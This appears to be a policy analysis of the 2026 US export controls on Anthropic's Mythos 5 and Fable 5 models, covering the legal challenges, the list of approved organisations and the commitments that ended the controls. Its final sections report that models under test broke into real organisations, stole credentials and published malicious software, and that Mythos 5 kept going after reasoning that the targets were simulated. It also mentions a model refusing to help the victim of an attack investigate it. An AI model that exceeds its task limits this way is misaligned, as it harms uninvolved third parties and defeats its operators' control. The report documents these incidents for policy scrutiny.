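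Kessler's answer works well for section 744.22(b), under which BIS alone informs the company. It does not address section 4817, under which other agencies take part earlier, in deciding which technologies need control. BIS may be able to send a letter without another agency's approval but still need the technology to be identified first.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He would neither confirm nor deny them. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to another part of the department, CAISI.

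That is difficult to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI was only peripherally involved, and with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The accounts could all be true if CAISI assessed how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and officials elsewhere judged the jailbreak, but the department has not published an assessment that would show this.

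Other members worried about the precedent. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to ignore the process in Trump's executive order were now aware of those tools. He also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but he told Keith Self, a Republican, that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

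Members of Congress had asked for the legal reasoning much earlier, in the letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. They cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for the notice requirement, but the requirement exists. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical reports behind it, and whether the department had tested other models, including those with public weights, by the same standard.

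The four also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted, who in the administration would decide, and whether other developers had received similar letters or soon would. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified session if necessary, which would have let Lutnick explain himself without making sensitive details public.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

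The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington. The Next Web reported that Legion's development team included Canadian nationals working from Canada. This probably strengthened Legion's position, because the letter covered those developers directly. If an American customer without foreign staff had sued, the government might have replied that Anthropic, not the government, had chosen to switch the models off for Americans.

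Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued. It said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that loses ground while AI is advancing so fast cannot win it back.

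The claim under the first act was probably the strongest, since it raised the questions about technology, exports and missing procedure. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was harder to make because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions taken under it from that law, including its rules on judicial review. Legion could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him. The emergency-powers claim had a possible basis even though Lutnick had not relied on that law, because section 4817 forbids controls on anything that the emergency-powers act exempts. Those exemptions protect personal communications and informational materials such as publications, and a customer could argue that some of a model's answers fall into those categories.

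No judge ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane, which also advised companies on their AI contracts, said the larger questions remained. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer says the case was about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for her client, and the government would dispute at least the claim about evidence.

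Courts generally decide only live disputes, and by July there was no order left to block. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too soon for a ruling, so Legion could have tried to continue its case, but it had little reason to pay for that once it had Fable 5 back. Anthropic was better placed to sue because the letter was addressed to it, but it negotiated instead and thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A developer that wants its product back within weeks will usually prefer a deal to a lawsuit. Commerce withdrew the controls before any court ruled against it, so it can use the same legal theory again, and the next developer will have the same reason to settle.

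### Other legal powers

Commerce could have regulated dangerous models more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use classification 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main control list. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer could check its models against them. This would address the complaint about singling out one company. However, it would take longer than sending a letter, and BIS might have to reveal something about tests that the government prefers to keep classified. Publishing a classification also would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

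The President also has emergency economic powers, which Reddie lists among the authorities that might apply to AI. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and restrict transactions with foreigners. Using the Act would avoid the argument about what counts as technology. But he would have to declare the emergency publicly, and customers could use the Act's exemption for informational materials to challenge the restrictions.

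The government can also stop buying from a company, and it had already done this to Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), a Congressional Research Service paper, gives the background. During contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic had asked to exclude two military uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes.

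Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling | 27 August: judge strikes down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors | 25 September: court upholds the designation |
| Result | Contractors may do business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems |

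The California judge temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's directive on 26 March, and in August found that the Pentagon had violated the Administrative Procedure Act and Anthropic's rights under the First and Fifth Amendments, which protect free speech and fair legal process. Neither final ruling decides whether the June export order was lawful, because they concern different statutes. Together, the rulings show that courts will examine national-security measures against an AI company, and that the result can depend on which statute the government chose.

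Just Security reported speculation that the export order was a continuation of this dispute, which David Sacks denied. The order put more pressure on Anthropic than the earlier measure because it took the company's best model away from every customer at once. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue was running at more than $47 billion by May, according to Harris and Cho, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer and spend months in court.

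## The partial restoration of 26 June to approved organisations

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the talks led to a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday 26 June. It allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, who had met him and other senior officials in the preceding days. The first letter had gone to Dario Amodei. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped to reduce friction.

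Several news organisations saw the letter and quoted from it. The list of organisations, which Lutnick called Annex A, apparently remains unpublished.

### The letter clause by clause

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government since 12 June on the risks of both models, and that this had "yielded significant progress". He had therefore determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

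The published quotations don't identify those safeguards, and Axios said it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick probably meant controls on who could use Mythos 5 and how Anthropic supervised those users. He is very unlikely to have meant classifiers that block cybersecurity requests, because the model has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. His finding covered only "certain trusted partners", so he could still consider the same measures inadequate for anyone else.

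Lutnick's next clause records Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. He did not elaborate, but the word "releases" suggests that officials expected some say in future launches. Anthropic published fuller commitments four days later.

Lutnick then lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for three groups:

- the organisations in Annex A
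- the foreign employees of those organisations
- Anthropic's own foreign employees

The exemption covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and releases to foreigners inside the United States. The need to establish each user's nationality had forced the worldwide shutdown. Under the exemption, Anthropic only needed to know which organisation a user worked for. Anthropic's staff were also exempt, so its foreign engineers could work on the model again.

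The wording still left it unclear whether some people had access. If a utility listed in Annex A hired a foreign contractor through an agency, the contractor might not count as its employee. A listed bank's London subsidiary is normally a legally separate company, so its staff may have had access only if Annex A also named the subsidiary.

All other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice". Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 among the exemptions, so a French engineer at Anthropic could now work on Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

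Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements for both models "should circumstances change", and to change the list of organisations "at any time". The second power is broader because it doesn't depend on a change in circumstances. A power company that built its security checks around Mythos 5 could lose access to it as suddenly as everyone did on 12 June.

### Why the less guarded model came back first

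The government let the model with fewer safeguards return first. Lutnick did not explain this choice in the passages that journalists quoted, but there are several likely reasons for it.

The jailbreak Amazon reported mattered because Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5's approved users already have access to its cybersecurity abilities, so they would gain little from a jailbreak. Officials could therefore doubt Fable 5's classifiers and still allow Mythos 5 if they trusted its users.

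Officials could also check about 100 organisations in two weeks, but not hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users. Anthropic had already vetted its Glasswing partners, and it offered Mythos 5 only for defensive work. It described the organisations on the list as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Their loss of access harmed security most directly, because they needed the model to find flaws in systems that many people rely on.

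Fable 5 was not ready to return on the same terms. Talks about it were due to continue over the weekend, and US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the company addressed their security concerns. Wingrove and Metz took the continuing ban as a sign that the government was still wary of making the underlying technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits. But the department withdrew the controls only four days later, which suggests that officials were mainly waiting for Anthropic to finish the repair and settle its commitments.

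### The organisations on the list

Albergotti and Smith (2026) broke the story in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reporting that more than 100 American institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. A source gave Reuters the same number and said many were Fortune 500 companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which had seen the letter, wrote of "dozens" of companies and partners, according to GigaLaw's summary in *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. In NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, a reporter called it "a small list of American companies". These descriptions are compatible if the list had slightly over 100 names.

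In a statement quoted by DW, Anthropic said that the organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which is the only public hint about the criteria for approval.

The list of approved organisations probably overlapped heavily with Project Glasswing's membership. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to "the broader set of domestic and international partners" in the programme. This implies that at least some approved organisations were Glasswing members, and that some American members were still waiting. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) lists prominent members such as Cisco and Nvidia. These companies are plausible candidates for Annex A, but membership does not establish that any of them was on it.

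Before 12 June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing's 200 or so members. Most had only the older Mythos Preview, so some organisations on the list may have been getting Mythos 5 for the first time.

Lutnick had the final decision, because Anthropic could not exempt an organisation from a licence requirement. Anthropic may have proposed candidates for the new list, or officials may have drawn it up themselves. Officials cannot simply have reused the list of 111 organisations that they had reportedly approved for Mythos Preview, because many of those were foreign.

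Annex A reportedly included government agencies, although an agency in Washington whose staff are all US citizens needed no exemption from an export rule. If officials listed such agencies anyway, they were probably treating the annex as a general list of approved users, which is more than the law required.

### Four users under the letter

Whether a person needed a licence depended partly on how the Export Administration Regulations define a foreign person. The term covers anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee. It also covers foreign governments, international organisations such as NATO, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States.

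The June controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign persons within it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

The table applies these rules to four imagined users between 26 and 30 June. The foreign employees in it do not have green cards.

| User | What the letter allowed | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US utility with a Canadian engineer | Mythos 5 for the utility and the engineer, without a licence | Mythos 5, as soon as Anthropic could restore it |
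| Unlisted US firm with a foreign employee | No exemption, so the foreign employee needed a licence; American staff in the United States did not | No Mythos 5 |
| Unlisted US firm with only US citizens, all working in the United States | No exemption, but the firm had never needed a licence | No Mythos 5 |
| British bank already in Glasswing | No exemption, so the bank needed a licence | No Mythos 5, though it may have kept Mythos Preview |

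The Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 even from Toronto, because Lutnick had exempted exports as well as releases inside the United States. If she had held a green card, she would not have needed the exemption to use it at the utility's American offices.

The second firm could in theory have used Mythos 5 by denying its foreign employee access. Anthropic would then have had to trust the firm to enforce that rule every day. If the employee had borrowed a colleague's account, Anthropic could have been responsible for an unlicensed export.

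The export controls had never covered Americans using the model in the United States, so they did not stop Anthropic from restoring Mythos 5 to a firm there with only US citizens. Anthropic nevertheless restored it only to the organisations the administration had approved, and Annex A therefore worked as a list of permitted customers. Axios wrote that export controls remained in place for every other organisation, which describes the practical result but not the legal scope of the controls. Anthropic had good reasons to be cautious, since it was still negotiating over Fable 5 and could not easily verify a firm's claim to employ only Americans. Such a firm also had no right to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had always reserved for partners it selected. The controls would have applied even to this firm if an employee had used the model in London.

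The British bank is a realistic case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported an Anthropic executive's statement in April that the company would bring Mythos to British financial institutions within a week. Passing Anthropic's vetting did not exempt the bank from the licence requirement. It could probably still use the older model, because about 200 Glasswing firms kept their earlier access during the ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. If the bank had a subsidiary incorporated in New York, that subsidiary would have counted as an American company and been in a similar position to the second firm.

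### Objections to the list and the government's case for it

Critics objected to the secrecy of the selection. "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded," said John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech organisation. He told reporters that this gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*.

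The government could answer that publishing the list would show attackers whose accounts to steal. Anthropic had publicly named several Glasswing members in April, which weakens that argument for the best-known companies. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the criteria, which officials could have published without naming any organisation. A water company could then have judged whether it was worth asking for access.

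There was also no known way to appeal. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly, who had supported the June order, asked the administration how a company affected by such restrictions could get notice, present technical evidence and have a decision reconsidered. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), also requested the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions, and gave officials 30 days to reply. An organisation missing from Annex A was in an even weaker position than Anthropic, because it could not know whether anyone had considered it.

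Allied governments and companies had a different complaint. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation on the list was American. It argued that excluding allies and foreign AI safety institutes would not better prepare the United States for a shared emergency, such as a global financial crash caused with AI, and would weaken the evidence and cooperation needed to handle one. An attack on a London bank can quickly disrupt its counterparties in New York, so protecting only American organisations still leaves them exposed to attacks on foreign ones.

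Officials had reasons to restore access to American organisations first. They could investigate them more easily, and they already suspected one foreign partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Those reasons are much weaker for the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a government body in an allied country and had already tested Mythos Preview.

The selection also favoured large firms. A big company with the model can repair its systems sooner than a smaller competitor, and can advertise that it has done so. A small hospital group may need more help but is less likely to be known to officials. There is a practical argument for starting with large organisations, though, because a company with few security staff may be unable to check the model's findings or keep its account secure. In September Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, said that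 some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.

The best defence of the list is probably that it could be drawn up quickly. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said that officials had "worked diligently" over "just two weeks" to protect both national security and American leadership in AI. Public criteria and an appeals process would have taken longer, leaving defenders without Mythos 5 in the meantime.

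A short list also limits the harm if something goes wrong. When Glasswing expanded in early June, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam warned that more partners meant "a larger blast radius if controls fail". He still supported the expansion as a form of collective defence, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

Officials could also correct mistakes by removing an organisation that misused the model or adding one they had overlooked. But this flexibility made access unreliable. The five senators argued that customers who cannot predict when they will lose an American model will turn to Chinese ones. They pointed out that shares in a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched.

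The senators also cited a company that OpenAI's models had broken into in July. The company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because an American one refused to help. That refusal was caused by safeguards, not the list, so it supports the senators' argument only if American developers made their models more restrictive out of fear of the government.

### How access widened after 30 June

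Annex A had legal force for only four days. When the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed an exemption to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner. Mythos 5 still remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Chatham House had assumed on 2 July that the European Union would regain the access it had lost.

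Anthropic was free to keep Mythos 5 restricted, as it had done before the order. But it said it was coordinating the expansion with the US government, so foreign partners could not easily tell which of the two was withholding their access.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the longest publicly known wait for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Glasswing. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes how the order came before the talks had finished and changed the character of a meeting arranged weeks earlier. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence.

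The export controls explain only part of that delay. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of access, and that the American restrictions complicated those talks. It adds that access for foreign institutions remained "in limbo" even after the government eased the restrictions.

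By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it launched for approved partners on 1 September. Neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute, which had worked with Mythos 5, received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did receive the model, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies.

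Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, so it is unclear whether the government influenced it. The export controls had ended two months earlier, so they cannot have required it. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before, which is evidence against a general American policy of excluding British testers.

Anthropic's public statements suggested that access would widen. Carlson said in September that the company wanted the US government and its Five Eyes intelligence allies, including Britain, to have "all its tools", and that Mythos would become available in classified settings. The company began offering Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products in August and opened its tiered application route in October.

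## The commitments that ended the export controls on 30 June

Lutnick sent Anthropic a third letter on Tuesday 30 June, four days after he had let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. He withdrew the June controls entirely, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer either model to foreign customers or to let its foreign engineers work on it.

### The three commitments and the reserved right

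Lutnick announced the decision on X, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He based it on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, the risk that they would reach foreign military intelligence. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June, so Lutnick could end the controls without admitting that imposing them was wrong. He did not explain what had changed, and Fox Business wrote that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

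Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three commitments that Lutnick said Anthropic had made:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

By 30 June, the commitment on protocols and standards also covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had limited it to the "Covered Models", Axios reported. The wider scope was probably the government's most valuable gain, because Anthropic launched successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 1 September, and a promise about those two models alone would soon have meant little.

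In the last paragraph of his letter, Lutnick wrote that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter". It could require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. A change outside Anthropic's control, such as a foreign attack using a rival's model, might be enough.

Spencer Fane objected that the specific terms of the commitments were secret and that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing the controls. Lutnick also offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers could not tell whether the government expected the same promises from them, and the businesses that had lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days gained no right to a warning before any future suspension.

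The government can reply that nobody could have listed in June every way a future model might be dangerous. But the reservation probably gave it little new legal power. Commerce can send another is-informed letter whenever the law allows one, and if the first order lacked a legal basis, a sentence in a later letter would not provide one.

### Anthropic's four undertakings

Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day. It acknowledged that the list combined existing work with new proposals.

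| Undertaking | What existed before | What was new | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models and safeguards | Nearly two years of testing with US government partners before releases | Expanded access, with Anthropic staff assigned to work alongside government testers | Only if Anthropic or the government publishes the results |
| Rapid information sharing | Public reports on threats, and government tests of earlier safeguards | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks, threat reports before publication, and a part in the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Hardly, because the notices are private |
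| Staff and computing power for joint research | Joint testing | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power | No, because Anthropic gave no amounts or dates |
| A common industry standard | No agreed way to judge a jailbreak | Help with writing a voluntary standard, plus tests and tools for the government to use | Partly, because drafts are public |

The two lists only partly overlap. Early access and the industry standard would help Anthropic keep its promise on protocols, and information sharing would help it keep its promise to report malicious activity. Joint research has no obvious counterpart in Lutnick's letter, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic would be in breach if it provided less computing power than officials expected.

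Anthropic also left itself room for judgement. It promised early access only for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and did not say who decides which models qualify. It promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks, but it considers the jailbreak behind the June order minor. On a strict reading, Anthropic would not have to report the next finding of that kind, but it would be unwise to rely on that reading because such a finding had just cost it 18 days of sales.

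Some of the promises would have helped on 12 June. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and would begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

Outsiders do review Anthropic's safety work, but their reviews can be limited. In October, researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions. Readers can therefore have some confidence in METR's judgement of Anthropic's reasoning, but METR did not independently check the underlying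 facts. No one is known to have reviewed the June commitments even to this extent.

### Why the government reversed its decision

The official explanation is that Anthropic had dealt with the risk. The journalists Frenkel and Swanson reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after weeks of talks about the models' safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and officials had said beforehand that they would lift the restrictions once the company addressed their concerns. The timing is consistent with the official explanation, but the technical case for it is weaker because Anthropic itself said an attacker could still get the same results from Opus 4.8.

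The repair makes more sense as a response to a complaint about Anthropic's behaviour. Two days after the order, a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns and said it had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). An official who thought this would have wanted proof that Anthropic would act when asked, and even a repair of limited technical value could provide it.

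Lutnick's remarks on 1 September support this reading. He said the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Axios also reported that clashing personalities had made the dispute worse, and that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had helped end it.

Officials may also have decided that Amazon's finding was less serious than they had feared. They had more than two weeks to study it and could easily have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI thought well of even the old safeguards.

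However, no official has publicly said that the finding was overstated. On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler still defended the order before Congress as the product of the government's "own independent assessments", according to S&P Global. Neither man was speaking specifically about Amazon's examples. Officials' silence is also weak evidence of what they privately concluded, because they had reasons not to admit a mistake. A customer was suing over the order, and members of Congress were asking for the evidence behind it.

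The government faced considerable outside pressure. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June had asked for answers by 26 June, the day he partly restored access, though this may be a coincidence. Security professionals had called the threat overstated. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the government's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", so he was probably aware of the damage to American companies' reputation abroad.

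But officials were still exercising control over new models in general. OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 at their request. Anthropic was also under pressure because it was preparing to go public and competing with OpenAI to do so first. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility from the administration or the risk of another shutdown could hinder the share sale.

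Officials most likely wanted evidence of Anthropic's cooperation and a say in future releases, and settled once they had both. Pressure on both sides helps explain why this took 18 days rather than several months. Doubts about the original finding may also have made it easier for officials to accept a modest repair, but confirming this would require internal records.

### What cooperation had and had not bought

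Anthropic's cooperation with the government before June did not prevent the suspension order. The company had taken part in nearly two years of joint testing and had spent much of the spring working with officials on the approach behind Trump's executive order of 2 June. Those officials came from the White House, the security agencies, and the Treasury and Commerce departments, whose heads then led the action against Anthropic.

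A person close to Anthropic said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and "received its approval to deploy it", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The source quoted by Axios had said only that officials knew the launch date and did not object. If there was an approval, it was informal and may have come from testers who could not bind Lutnick or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In either case, Anthropic had reason to think that the government accepted the launch until it learned otherwise three days later.

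The June settlement only partly solves this problem. Lutnick wrote that his department and the company had reviewed Fable 5 together to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", and that the model now had approval. The phrase reads more naturally as agreement among agencies, although Bove took "alignment" to mean that the model would serve American interests. Such agreement would be an improvement on 12 June, when the department's testers and its leaders may have held different opinions of the same safeguards. But the published terms do not require officials to accept their own testers' results or to finish testing by a set date, so Commerce could still act against a model that had passed every test.

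Besides getting its products back, Anthropic gained a better chance of settling the next dispute early. If its engineers already work beside government testers, officials can ask them to reproduce a reported jailbreak before anyone sets a 90-minute deadline. The government gained regular access to new models and showed other developers that it could get it without a new law.

### What happened to the commitments

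Commerce is not known to have reimposed the controls, invoked the reserved right or accused Anthropic of a breach. In October, Harris and Cho described the controls as lifted, and no public report of a new order against the company had appeared by late November. The full terms of the commitments appear to remain unpublished.

There is some evidence that Anthropic kept its commitments. It published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum has since developed further, and opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. American testing bodies reportedly received Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, which is consistent with the commitment on early access. Anthropic has not published a figure for the computing power it promised.

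The evidence on detecting risks is mixed. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of that risk for the worse. Most of those months must have come before the commitment of 30 June, and Anthropic reported the gap openly. But the June dispute was about whether officials could rely on Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards, and the company had misjudged this one.

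### The July disclosure

A harder test of the commitments came on 30 July, a month after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems.

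In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
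| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems | Continued, after reasoning that everything was simulated |
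| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. It changed its view in September, after a deeper analysis led it to conclude that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It was most concerned about Mythos 5. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

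Anthropic runs tests of this kind before launching a model, so Mythos 5 had probably attacked real systems before the June dispute began. If so, Anthropic and the government spent 18 days arguing about a jailbreak of Fable 5, unaware that the same underlying model had already broken into a company without a jailbreak.

### Whether the conditions cover a model's own actions

Lutnick's commitments were a response to the fear that people would misuse the models. In July, the models went beyond an exercise that Anthropic's own testers had given them, and no hostile user was involved.

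The commitment to detect and address security risks is broad enough to cover this, because a model that breaks into a company is a security risk whoever started it. Anthropic can say that it found the incidents itself, stopped its cyber tests on the day it saw the first signs and told the affected organisations within days. None of the victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. But "proactively" is a generous word for a search that began only after a competitor's disclosure and covered incidents dating back months.

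The promise to report malicious activity applies less clearly to the July incidents. "Malicious" usually implies bad intentions, and Anthropic says it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task. Its undertaking refers to jailbreaks and "misuse patterns", and the incidents were neither. An official could reply that Mythos 5 had published malicious software and stolen credentials, and that the victims were harmed as much as they would have been by a criminal. In its July post, Anthropic said it had notified Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of the software registry. It did not mention telling a government body, though it may have done so privately.

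The commitment on protocols and standards for releases has a larger gap. The incidents happened during testing, and one of the models was an internal research model. A rule about what a developer must do before release would come too late for such a model, and might never apply to it. Early access for government testers could add to the danger if they also switch off the safeguards and fail to isolate the model. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

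Commerce could still have used its reserved right, because the discovery that Mythos 5 attacks real companies is a change in circumstances. But an export licence would have been a poor remedy, because the law cited in June concerns foreigners receiving controlled technology, and the July incidents did not depend on who received it. American staff could have tested Mythos 5 in the United States without a licence, and the model could have done the same damage.

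The incidents also raise doubts about restricting a model to trusted partners. The June repair did not affect the incidents because the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three attacks it disclosed in July. Mythos 5's approved users also work without those safeguards, and vetting them does not stop the model from exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said the company was preparing security practices for these partners. Anthropic had already asked outside testers to isolate models from the internet by default, state clearly which targets are off limits and monitor each run in real time. These measures address the July failures more directly than anything in the published terms of 30 June.

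Anthropic also paused some tests and higher-risk training for several weeks. It later signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to records and staff. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but that was a separate study of how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

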